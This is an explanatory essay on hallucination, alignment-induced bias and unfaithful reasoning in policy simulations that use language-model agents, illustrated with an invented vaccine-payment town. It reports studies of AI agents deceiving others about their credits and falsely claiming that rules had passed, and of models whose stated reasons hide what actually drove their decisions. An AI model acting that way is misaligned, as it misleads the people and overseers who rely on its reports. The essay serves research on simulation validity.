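# Hallucination and alignment-induced bias in policy simulations that use language-model agents

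## What is a policy simulation with language-model agents, and what would make it valid?

A policy simulation is a computer experiment that compares simulated outcomes with and without a policy. For decades researchers have built these simulations with artificial people who follow written rules. Since 2023 some have replaced the rules with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent in these newer simulations is a language model prompted to act as one person or organisation, usually with a memory of earlier events. Its persona is the description it acts out, such as age, job and views. A researcher might create 300 agents whose personas match a town's census, announce a payment for getting vaccinated, and count how many accept the vaccine.

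A field trial of a vaccine payment costs money and takes months, while a simulation can try several versions of the payment before the trial recruits anyone. Researchers can also simulate experiments that would be unethical to run, such as a government spreading a false rumour during an epidemic to see how far it travels. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, give similar reasons for using simulations, citing settings that are costly, difficult or unethical to study directly. However, the resulting estimates may be wrong because agents invent facts and reasons, and because the training that makes models helpful and safe shifts their behaviour away from what people do.

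### Agents that follow written rules

Agent-based modelling starts from individuals instead of totals. The modeller writes a rule for each agent, lets the agents interact and observes the resulting pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, compare this to a flock of starlings, which has no leader and moves as it does because each bird responds to its neighbours. They trace the method in social science to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s.

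A rule can be very short. The Bass model describes how a new product spreads, and Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, set out its agent-based form. In each simulated year the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, for every agent that has not yet adopted the product. It then applies one line:

IF x₁ < p or x₂ < q × (adopting neighbours ÷ all neighbours), THEN the agent adopts.

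Here p stands for the influence of advertising and q for the influence of neighbours. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, an agent with four adopters among ten neighbours adopts with a probability of 1 − (0.99 × 0.94), or about 7% a year. To simulate an advertising campaign, the modeller raises p to, say, 0.03, which raises the probability to about 9%, and anyone who doubts the result can trace it to the change in p.

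According to Larooij and Törnberg, social scientists have long complained that the rules in such models are too simple to represent people, who remember, argue and tell stories, and that modellers often chose the rules by intuition, with little data. Different rules can also produce the same overall pattern, so a good match to the pattern does not show that the rule is right. Language models could represent people more realistically, but Larooij and Törnberg expect them to make the lack of testing against data worse.

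### One time step with a language model

With a language-model agent there is no line of code that gives the probability of adoption. The modeller writes a prompt, and the model's reply is the decision. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, describe each agent as a function that takes a message m and the current state s of the world and returns an action a:

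f : (m, s) → a

A separate set of rules fixes how agents interact and how the world changes. Agents now receive the policy as text, so they can react to the wording of an announcement, to its sender or to a rumour about it, none of which the Bass rule represents. However, f is encoded in billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can work out what it is by reading them.

Many designs borrow their parts from *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 agents in a small simulated town resembling a video game. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) adapts those parts to one-week steps in VacSim, a vaccine-policy simulation. In an invented example of this type of simulation, an agent represents Rosa, a 52-year-old warehouse worker who distrusts the health ministry, in the sixth week of an epidemic.

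The program begins the prompt with Rosa's persona. It then retrieves a selection of memories, because the full record of what the agent has seen and done would not fit usefully into a prompt. Park and colleagues score every entry on recency, importance and relevance, rescale each score to run from 0 to 1, and add the three. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the program last retrieved the entry. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the program stores the entry. Relevance measures how similar the entry's text is to the present situation. A friend's fever after a vaccination three weeks ago might score 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0, and this morning's breakfast 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the program would include the fever in the prompt and leave out the breakfast. Every so often the model also condenses recent entries into a more general statement, such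 as "Rosa worries about side effects", which the program stores as another memory.

The prompt then gives the agent's observations, which are the week's news, the infection figures and, in the run with the policy, the announcement of a $50 payment. It also includes messages from other agents. The model writes a message in Rosa's name, which other agents will receive the following week, and returns an action, in this case an answer to whether she would accept the vaccine today. The program delivers the message, adds the week's events to the agent's memory and updates the shared world, for example by removing one dose from the clinic's stock. Some designs check that the action is possible before updating the world. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) explains that, without such a check, agents may propose actions that the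 available resources or the rules of the scenario do not allow. After every agent has had its turn, the program calculates that week's hesitancy, which is the share of agents that would refuse the vaccine.

### The treatment effect

A single run cannot show what the payment did. For that the researcher needs the treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between a run with the policy and an otherwise identical run without it. In a notation close to that of Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*:

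Δ = E[Y | policy] − E[Y | no policy]

Y is the outcome, and E is its average over repeated runs. Suppose hesitancy ends at 45% without the payment and at 38% with it. Then Δ = 38 − 45 = −7 percentage points.

"Otherwise identical" covers the personas, the model, the prompts and the starting conditions, but not everything that happens afterwards. Agents will write to each other about the payment, and the researcher must let them, since such talk may be part of how a payment works. Zheng and colleagues also count the whole population in a run as one observation. Agents that receive each other's messages are not independent, so one run with 300 agents does not provide 300 independent observations, and researchers repeat the run instead. Five runs without the payment might end at 43, 44, 45, 46 and 47%, and five with it at 36, 37, 38, 39 and 40%. The difference between the averages is still −7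 points, with a standard error of one point.

That one point is random noise. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Twenty runs of each kind instead of five would halve the standard error. More runs would not reduce an error that pushes every run in the same direction.

### Invented facts, invented reasons and the effect of alignment

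A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the opening of an angry letter to a newspaper, it continues the letter. Developers turn a base model into an aligned model by training it further to be helpful and safe. Typically, they first train it on examples of good replies to instructions, then have people compare pairs of replies and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) point out in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that nearly all research using language models as stand-ins for people has relied on aligned models.

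Alignment-induced bias is a systematic departure from human behaviour caused by this further training. Shapira and colleagues plausibly attribute it to raters, who approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate replies, whereas people in real negotiations also bluff and retaliate. An aligned model therefore tends to predict the behaviour people endorse rather than how they actually behave. Rosa's agent might accept the ministry's view much sooner than Rosa would. The bias is not universal, since aligned models in the same study predicted human choices better than base models did in one-shot games and simple lotteries.

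One might suspect that aligned models merely give less varied answers than people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, checked this. If the training only made a model more certain of its favourite answer, that answer would match people's choices at least as often as before. It did not, so lost randomness cannot be the whole explanation. (Their term "behavioural alignment" means resemblance to human behaviour, and by that measure the aligned models did worse than the base models from which they came.)

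Skewed training text affects a model even before alignment training. English-speaking and Western people wrote a disproportionate share of the text on the web, so a model has less to learn from about everyone else. Taillandier and colleagues distinguish this problem from the narrowing of behaviour that alignment training causes. Comparing a base model with its aligned version can help separate the two, because a distortion that appears only in the aligned version did not come from the original text alone.

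Hallucination is fluent output that neither the facts nor the information given to the model supports. Larooij and Törnberg mention an agent that "recalls" events it never experienced. Rosa's agent would be hallucinating if it blamed the closure of a local clinic when no such closure appeared in its prompt or in reality. Repeating a false rumour from another agent's message is not hallucination, because the rumour was in the prompt and people pass on rumours too. A hallucinated claim has no source, unlike the opinions an agent may take from the wrong people because of skewed text. A hallucination can start with an unlucky random draw, but it stops behaving like noise once the program stores the claim in memory, because the claim can then return in later prompts.

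An agent's reasoning is fabricated if it states a plausible reason that did not produce its choice. Suppose the agent refuses the vaccine "because Rosa cannot afford a day off", but refuses just as often after the researcher adds paid leave to the persona. The stated reason probably had no influence on the choice. A reason is also fabricated if the person represented would not have had it, even if it did influence the agent's choice.

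These kinds of errors can also cause homogenisation, the loss of differences between agents, either at the start or as they interact. For example, 300 distinct personas may give much the same answer.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification, which checks whether the simulation behaves as its designers intended, from validation, which checks whether it matches the part of the world it represents. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) gives the standard definitions. For the vaccine payment, verification would include confirming that the announcement reaches every agent in one run and none in the other, that each agent retrieves its own memories, and that a $50 payment affects agents at least as much as a $10 one. A simulation could pass all these checks even if none of its agents resembled a real person, so validation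 needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as a survey or a trial.

According to Sargent, a model is valid for a particular question under particular conditions, and the modellers should state the accuracy they require before development starts or very early in it. A simulation that predicts the effect of payments in cities may fail to predict the effect of mandates in the countryside. Larooij and Törnberg found, however, that many studies with language-model agents relied only on people's impressions of whether the agents were believable. Believability was a reasonable goal for Park and colleagues, who had games and other interactive software in mind, but it is a weak basis for spending public money.

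### Answers, distributions and effects

A simulation may get three things right. It may reproduce individual answers, so that the agent built from Rosa's interview replies as Rosa would. It may reproduce the distribution across people, so that 45% of the agents refuse, with the right spread between young and old. Or it may reproduce the effect of a change, so that hesitancy falls in the simulation by as much as it would in the town.

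Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Shuffling correct answers among the agents, for example, would preserve the overall distribution but make many individual answers wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports the reverse in digital twins, agents that each copy one real person. Their accuracy on individual answers was 87.7% of the human ceiling, yet their answers varied markedly less than people's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that, in networked games of cooperation, a model reproduced the group-level pattern of cooperation without the full variety of human strategies behind it.

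An official deciding whether to offer a payment needs to know its effect, here the simulated seven-point drop in hesitancy, much more than the starting level of 45%. If hesitancy in the real town would fall from 52% to 45%, the simulation is seven points too low both before and after the payment, but it estimates the payment's effect correctly. If hesitancy would instead fall from 45% to 44%, the simulation matches a survey taken before the policy but overstates the benefit sevenfold.

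The second case is a realistic worry. Li and Ji used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate-related interventions, and compared the results with two ordinary regressions. On individual answers, scored from 0 to 100, the language models were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, close to the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. On treatment effects they were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The countries with the most accurate predicted answers did not reliably have the most accurate predicted effects (the rank correlation was 0.10). All three were small models that newer ones have since overtaken, so newer models' errors may differ in size. The underlying problem does not depend on the model, since Zheng and colleagues prove that agents can match how often each person takes each action and still get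 the effect on the group wrong.

Effects have a direction and a size, but some policies have no effect, so simulations should be tested separately on whether they reproduce null results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes one comparison in which language models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in human samples. Any such test requires a human experiment for comparison, and Li and Ji note that this experiment often does not exist in the settings where people want simulations.

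## How do invented facts enter a simulation?

Rosa's persona gives her age, her job and her distrust of the health ministry, but not whether she has children, owns a car or has ever reacted badly to a vaccine. When another agent asks how she would get to the clinic, the model has to write something, and "I'd drive" sounds more like Rosa than "my description does not mention a car", so the model invents a car for her. Inventions can enter at several stages, from writing the personas to summarising old memories. The damage depends largely on what the agent does with them afterwards.

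### Gaps in a persona

The message about driving goes into the memory of Rosa's agent. Two weeks later the program may retrieve it, prompting the agent to offer a neighbour a lift to the clinic. The neighbour's agent, which had no other way of getting there, then accepts the vaccine, even though the simulation's designers never decided that either agent could travel.

Invented cars would do little harm if the model gave them to the right share of agents, but it has no information about that share in this town and may invent the same detail for nearly every agent. Suppose 60% of the town's warehouse workers own a car and the model gives one to 95% of the agents that represent them. Distance from the clinic then hardly affects the simulated result, and a mobile clinic looks like a waste of money.

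The policy can prompt agents to invent facts. For example, an offer of $50 starts conversations about money, in which agents may mention debts that are not in their personas. In the run without the payment, the subject may never come up. The two runs then differ in the agents' circumstances as well as in the policy.

### Personas written by a model

Some researchers fill the gaps in advance by having a model write the personas. Census tables usually report each characteristic separately, and combining characteristics at random can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance. Interviewing thousands of real people is expensive and raises privacy problems, whereas a model can write a detailed, plausible biography in seconds.

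Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured how model-generated persona details affect simulated opinion. They began with 1,000 basic personas for each US state, built without a language model from census data that record age, sex, race and state together. Language models then added varying amounts of detail. In one version, the model only chose details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. In another, it also added traits in its own words, such as political affiliation and leisure interests. In the freest version, it wrote an open-ended description. The experiments used six openly available models and produced about a million personas.

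When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the basic personas simulated the 2024 presidential election most accurately. As the personas included more model-written content, the simulated electorate moved left until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. Having a different model act out the personas did not remove the drift. Li and colleagues also compared simulated answers to 500 survey questions with those of real Americans and found a substantial bias that grew with the amount of model-written content.

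The biographies partly explain the skew. As the model wrote more, they became more positive, often using words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. A test of a vaccine payment on such a population would include few people who are short of money. The direction of the skew can vary, however, as one model the team tried, Yi-34B, leaned to the right.

The error here lies in the population as a whole. No single biography is false, because the person it describes does not exist. Each agent may act out its description faithfully, so a test of whether agents stay in character would not detect the error.

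### Misread data

Agents that represent institutions often receive figures as well as a role. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a land-use simulation in which one agent, the research supplier, analyses data on farming and conservation. Two lobby groups, two government institutions and a higher authority that sets goals and budgets receive its reports but cannot see the data.

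In a run without human participants, the research supplier compared policy goals with average outcomes over time, although nobody had instructed it to. An average can hide that supply started low and then overshot its goal, as meat supply did in this run. For example, if meat supply climbs steadily from 80 to 110 and the goal is 100, the average is 95, so the agent would report a shortfall even though supply now exceeds the goal.

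In another run, a person played the research supplier, with an AI assistant to help with analysis and drafting. The assistant suggested that meat supply had shown "significant fluctuations observed over the years", and the person submitted the statement uncorrected, although supply had grown steadily. The assistant could not see the graphs, so it would have needed to calculate a measure of variation, such as the standard deviation, to check the claim.

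Zeng and colleagues count both errors as hallucination, though the first is closer to a poor choice of method than to an invented fact. They think the false statement about fluctuations may have had only a trivial influence on the higher authority. That is plausible, but they did not compare the run with one without the statement. The other agents received the statement as evidence and had no figures to dispute it with.

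### False claims about money and rules

A simulated world usually keeps records of who owns what and which rules apply, but agents can contradict those records in conversation. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it reached zero.

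Some agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when the program's ledger showed that they still had credits. The researchers verified 18 such messages in the town run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven in the mixed town, four with Grok 4.1 Fast and three with Gemini 3 Flash. There were fewer separate incidents, because the same plea sent to five neighbours counts as five messages.

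Akkil and colleagues classify these claims as deception instead of hallucination, with good reason, because every prompt stated the agent's current balance. People also lie about money, and a realistic simulation of a benefits scheme may need agents that do so. But the motive is not always clear. One agent with about 15 credits announced that it was dying and never recharged, although a liar that was really running out of energy would have had reason to spend them on recharging.

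Another agent wrote "1 CC sent", meaning one credit, two seconds after the program had rejected its transfer for lack of funds. The program blocked the payment but let the message through, so a recipient that believed it could make plans for money that would never arrive. Comparing messages with the ledger can expose false claims like this one, but only if they concern something the ledger records.

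Agents also made false claims about rules. One announced "Article 15 is ACTIVE" although the town had rejected it. Another voted on a proposal that was rejected, then stated 37 hours later that it had passed. In the vaccine simulation, an agent could similarly tell its neighbours that the payment is $500 or that vaccination is now compulsory. The neighbours would then react to a policy that the researcher is not testing.

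False information can also come from the software that manages the simulated world. Agents in the mixed town proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The official record marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux. They were relying on the record, not hallucinating. But the administrator responsible for carrying out proposals was itself a language-model agent, so the error may well have started there.

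### Summaries and stored memories

When the model condenses older memories, it can change what they mean. Suppose Rosa's agent remembers that "a friend had a fever after the vaccination, perhaps from a cold". The model might summarize this as "the vaccine made Rosa's friend ill", which leaves out the possible cold and presents the vaccine as the cause. If later prompts contain only the summary, nothing in them casts doubt on that claim, and the agent may warn other people about the vaccine.

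Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same problem among agents that do practical work. Within a session, an agent can often catch a mistaken memory by checking its log of actions. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent treats it as fact. An agent that finds information missing may also make up a plausible explanation and continue as if it were true.

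An invented fact can do more harm in a simulation than in a chatbot's answer because the simulation program stores it and puts it into later prompts. A chatbot's mistake may mislead its reader, but it often goes no further than that conversation. The prompts in Emergence World included stored memories, summaries of past experiences and conversations, and a section of core beliefs that overrode all other context. A false belief in that section would take priority over correct information elsewhere in the prompt.

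The retrieval formula from *Generative Agents* can make the effect stronger, because each retrieval resets an entry's recency score to 1. After three weeks without retrieval, the hourly decay would reduce the score to 0.995⁵⁰⁴, or about 0.08 before rescaling. An invented allergy that comes up whenever agents discuss vaccines therefore keeps a high recency score, while the score of a true but less relevant memory falls. A frightening invented fact is also likely to get a high importance rating.

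Taillandier and colleagues warn that agents are prone to contradict themselves over long periods when their identity and circumstances depend on retrieved text instead of explicit variables in the simulation. Rosa might own a car in week 6 and need a bus in week 9 because the program retrieved different memories. By then, she may also have told ten neighbours about the car. If the neighbours repeated the claim, they would not be hallucinating, so a count of hallucinations would include only Rosa's first message. How far the claim spreads depends on which agents talk to each other.

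### Is hallucination now rare?

Zeng and colleagues cite hallucination rates below 1% for many models and suggest that this may be acceptable in many cases. Newer models have improved, but the reported rate depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% the same day. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm that evidently measures something different, found 51% for the same model at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

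Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. Its hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% at high effort. The 51% for GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, before Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. At those rates, if each model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 15 wrong answers to the other 30, and Argon about one. Guessing is clearly avoidable, but some of the most capable models still do it often.

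These figures come from factual questions, not role-play. A model that does not know the answer to a factual question can decline to give one. But whether Rosa owns a car has no correct answer unless her persona supplies it, and an agent that kept declining to discuss its own life would imitate a person poorly. A model could therefore score 4% on the test and still invent biographical details whenever its role calls for them. Low scores are more reassuring for agents that must recall outside facts, such as a vaccine's known side effects.

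Even a low rate of invention adds up over a long run. Suppose 2% of replies contain an invented fact and each of 300 agents replies once a week for 26 weeks. That gives 7,800 replies, about 156 of them with an invented fact. If the errors are independent, about 41% of the agents (1 − 0.98²⁶) will have made at least one by the end, and some of the invented facts will still be in the agents' memory.

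### Can some invention make agents more realistic?

N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee, who simulated the spread of rumours, defend some hallucinations in their short paper *"I apologize for my actions"*, published in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They accept that hallucinations can make behaviour unrealistic, but argue that an agent may also invent an explanation for something the designer overlooked, which makes the simulation more coherent. If nobody specified why Rosa was at the market on Tuesday, "to buy onions" is a reasonable answer and probably doesn't affect whether she accepts a vaccine.

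People misremember too, so agents with perfect memories would be unrealistic, but a model's errors are a good substitute for human ones only if they are similar in frequency and concern similar things. People may forget when they last had a vaccination, but they rarely make mistakes about how many children they have, whereas an agent can invent either just as easily if its persona doesn't specify it. The errors would also have to be biased in the same direction and occur among the same people. If those who distrust the ministry tend to remember side effects as worse than they were, agents that misremember at random would not reproduce that pattern, even with the right total number of errors.

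In a policy simulation, the agents' errors must also respond to the policy as people's errors do. Suppose some townspeople wrongly believe they have already had the vaccine, and a reminder letter corrects most of them. If the agents hold the same false belief but the program keeps retrieving it after the letter arrives, the simulation will understate the letter's effect, even if it matched the town perfectly beforehand.

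## Do agents' stated reasons explain their choices?

An agent that refuses a vaccine will usually give a reason if the prompt asks for one, but the reason may be fabricated. Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, call a reason faithful if it reflects how the model reached its choice, and adequate if it matches what the people represented would say in that situation. A fabricated reason lacks at least one of these qualities but may have the other. An agent might happen to give the true reason of the person it represents, even though that reason played no part in its own choice. Researchers can test faithfulness with experiments on the model alone, but they need evidence from people to test adequacy.

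### Why policy work needs reasons

Kim and Boggust give the example of automated phone calls about maternal health. One pregnant woman misses the call because her household shares a phone, and another does not answer because she distrusts the caller. The health service needs a different way to reach the first woman and must earn the second woman's trust. A simulation could predict the number of missed calls exactly and still lead to the wrong remedy if it got the reasons wrong.

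Agents that choose for the wrong reasons can also distort the estimated treatment effect. Suppose 45% of Rosa's town refuses the vaccine, 15 points because of cost and 30 because of distrust. In the simulation, 45% of agents also refuse, but 30 points are because of cost and 15 because of distrust. If a $50 payment persuades half of those who refuse because of cost and nobody else, refusal falls by 15 points in the simulation and by 7.5 in the town. Comparing the refusal rates before the payment would not reveal the problem.

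Kim and Boggust accept that matching behaviour is enough when a simulation is used only for prediction. This exception covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a prediction about an untried policy may depend on the reasons for the behaviour, as it does here.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this text reflects what drives the answer by changing something in the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect.

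Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular answer. Young then measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Across 12 openly available reasoning models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. In a policy simulation, an agent might similarly adopt a neighbour's opinion and then cite side effects as its reason.

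By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints about 87.5% of the time in their working but only about 28.6% of the time in their answers, so a simulation that stores only the agent's final message would lose most of these admissions. The exact rates are uncertain, since Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested decisions closer to those in a policy simulation, with models acting as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers. The researchers varied one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that shifted decisions but did not appear in the model's stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of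 the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern when rejecting the loan, but as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving it. Anyone who read only these reasons would conclude that debt had decided both cases.

The hidden influences the team found in hiring decisions each had an effect of about three to five points. That is small for a single applicant but not for a policy simulation, where the whole effect of a payment might be seven points.

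Written reasoning seems to matter more on hard questions. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on difficult reasoning problems. On the arithmetic, it mostly ignored the text and still reached the right answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in two much larger models. On easy questions, they could read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before it appeared in the text, whereas on hard ones they found signs of genuine reasoning.

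Whether Rosa accepts a vaccine is probably an easy question for a model, because her persona already mentions distrust. If so, her agent's stated reasoning may have little effect on its choice. This is an extrapolation, since both studies used questions with correct answers instead of personas.

An agent can also state a rule and then break it. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify a bet, their rule and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance at 42% when it needed only 16.7%. Under its rule, it should have raised the bet, but it matched the previous one, citing the hand's "marginal strength". In 99.5% of the 218 such contradictions, the decision was more cautious than the rule, so repeated runs would not average them out. Contradictions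 fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8% when the model was told to apply the rule mechanically.

The same agents nearly always carried out the decision they announced. When the prompt required Haiku to state its decision on a separate, labelled line, only 0.7% of its actions contradicted that decision. Searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise" overstated the figure at 26.4%, largely because the search also picked up options that the agent had considered and rejected.

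Some evidence suggests that models can report what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on the choices of 100 characters, each with randomly assigned weights for five features of a product. The character Macbeth, for example, might care a great deal about ceiling height when buying a flat. The training examples never showed the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave weights that correlated at 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

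Choosing on behalf of Macbeth resembles acting out a persona much more than solving a maths problem does, so this result deserves some weight. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and the researchers averaged ten reports for each character to reach it, so one answer from one agent would be less reliable.

### Would people give the same reasons?

An agent's stated reason may faithfully explain its choice and still not be one that the person it simulates would have had. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), of the company Kairosity, tested this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They showed descriptions of three sunscreens to 94 women in India aged 22 to 40 who had recently bought sunscreen. The products were a herbal sunscreen at 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist at 699, and one from a Korean prestige brand at 1,299. Each woman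 rated how likely she was to buy each product, from 1 to 5, and then wrote why. This gave 282 cells, one for each woman's response to each product.

A language model coded the written answers for seven kinds of reason, including price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients and how the product feels in daily use. A reason scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if it played no part. An answer such as "too expensive for every day, but I like that it isn't greasy" would score −1 for price, +1 for feel and 0 for the other five. The coding model could see the product description but not the rating, and was instructed not to count a feature as a reason merely because the product had it. A larger model rechecked the difficult answers.

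Pandey and Jajoo then built a model to predict the ratings:

predicted rating = f(D, K, X, Z)

D is the woman's background, K her experience with sunscreen, X the product and Z her coded reasons. The function f is a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits the size of the weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. For women whose answers were not used to fit it, its predictions were off by an average of 0.863 points without the reasons and 0.625 with them. The reasons therefore carried information that the women's background, their experience with sunscreen and the product did not.

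The next step was to keep this prediction model fixed and feed it simulated reasons. A model from the GPT-5 family received D, K, X and the list of possible reasons, and predicted which ones each woman would give. Pandey and Jajoo tested these predictions on 30 difficult cells:

| Reasons fed to the prediction model | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None (all set to 0) | 1.760 |
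| Human reasons shuffled between cells | 1.853 |
| Simulated by a language model | 2.276 |

The woman's own reasons have an unfair advantage because she wrote them about the same product just after rating it. The simulated reasons did worse than both no reasons and shuffled reasons, which are fairer comparisons.

The language model's main failure was repeating the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, so her answer scored −1 for both natural ingredients and trust in the evidence. In a simulated answer, natural ingredients may instead count in the product's favour, because the product description presents them as an advantage. In the vaccine simulation, the ministry's announcement takes the place of the product description. If it says that $50 will cover time off work, agents may give that as their reason for accepting, even if time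 off was never the obstacle. Only the run with the policy contains the announcement, so subtracting one run from the other would not remove this error.

The simulated lists of reasons were also too long. They included 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but the women had given only 21% of the reasons on the lists. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey about how drone operators should handle personal data. Language models' answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for people's answers, and were more alike. Priorities also differed. Among people, 29.6% wanted their data deleted, but only 11.1% of the models' answers included this request.

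The sunscreen study is small and covers one type of product. Pandey and Jajoo chose the 30 cells because they were difficult, so the figures do not show how simulated reasons perform on ordinary cases. Even predictions from the women's own reasons had about twice the usual error in these cells. The women also explained their ratings after choosing them, and some may have adjusted their reasons to fit, which would make human reasons look better at predicting ratings than they are. Language models coded the women's reasons and may have misread some of them.

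*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests why simulated reasons go wrong. It describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the recorded characteristics of one participant in the European Social Survey. The personas determined the agents' answers to 15 attitude questions far more strongly than the same characteristics determined people's answers. Rosa's agent may therefore cite distrust whenever it refuses, because distrust is one of the few facts about her in its persona. The real Rosa might distrust the ministry but refuse because she is afraid of needles.

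*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports the same kind of problem in statistical relationships. In an indirect relationship, one thing affects another through a third. For example, distrust might stop people reading health leaflets, which might make them less likely to get vaccinated. Four of the seven indirect relationships that were not significant in the human data were significant in the models' pooled answers. Pooling can make even a weak relationship significant, so the count may overstate the difference between the models and people. But a policymaker who relied on such a result might pay for better leaflets that don't increase vaccination.

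### Is predicting a choice the same as explaining it?

Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that an agent can correctly predict that Rosa will refuse, and give a reason any psychologist would find sensible, without explaining her decision. Accurate predictions show that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, and sensible reasons show that it can write a believable account. A system could do both by guessing the choice and then making up a story about it. An explanation has to identify something that actually shaped the decision.

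Wang therefore asks researchers to name the factor that supposedly explains the choice and to find a test that an agent would fail if it only made up convincing reasons. If the factor is cost, an employer could offer paid leave to some workers and not to others, and the agents would have to predict who changes their mind. An agent that only made up reasons, and saw only the final decisions, could explain each one convincingly but could not make that prediction. Passing the test would support the explanation only for the people and the type of decision it covered.

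One objection is that people also make up reasons after the fact. Psychologists have found that people often cannot observe what shaped their own judgements. In an experiment that Wang cites, the experimenters secretly switched participants' choices, and participants then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. An agent that rationalises might therefore be more realistic.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, reply that people's justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memories, values and beliefs about cause and effect, whereas a model assembles its justifications from patterns in language. This claim is too sweeping, because GPT-4o could partly report the weights behind its choices. Wang argues more convincingly that psychologists do not take people's explanations at face value either, but treat them as data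 whose value depends on how the researcher obtained them. The same caution should apply to agents' explanations.

The objection is valid for some purposes, such as studying what people will tell an interviewer or a neighbour, which requires agents that rationalise as people do. But a researcher who wants to predict the effect of a payment needs to know what causes people's choices, and even a perfect copy of their stated reasons may leave those causes out. This also limits Kim and Boggust's idea of adequacy, which compares an agent's reasons with what people would say. They recognise that people have only partial access to their own reasoning, and recommend checking self-reports against other research on the same group.

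### Why do fluent reasons mislead readers?

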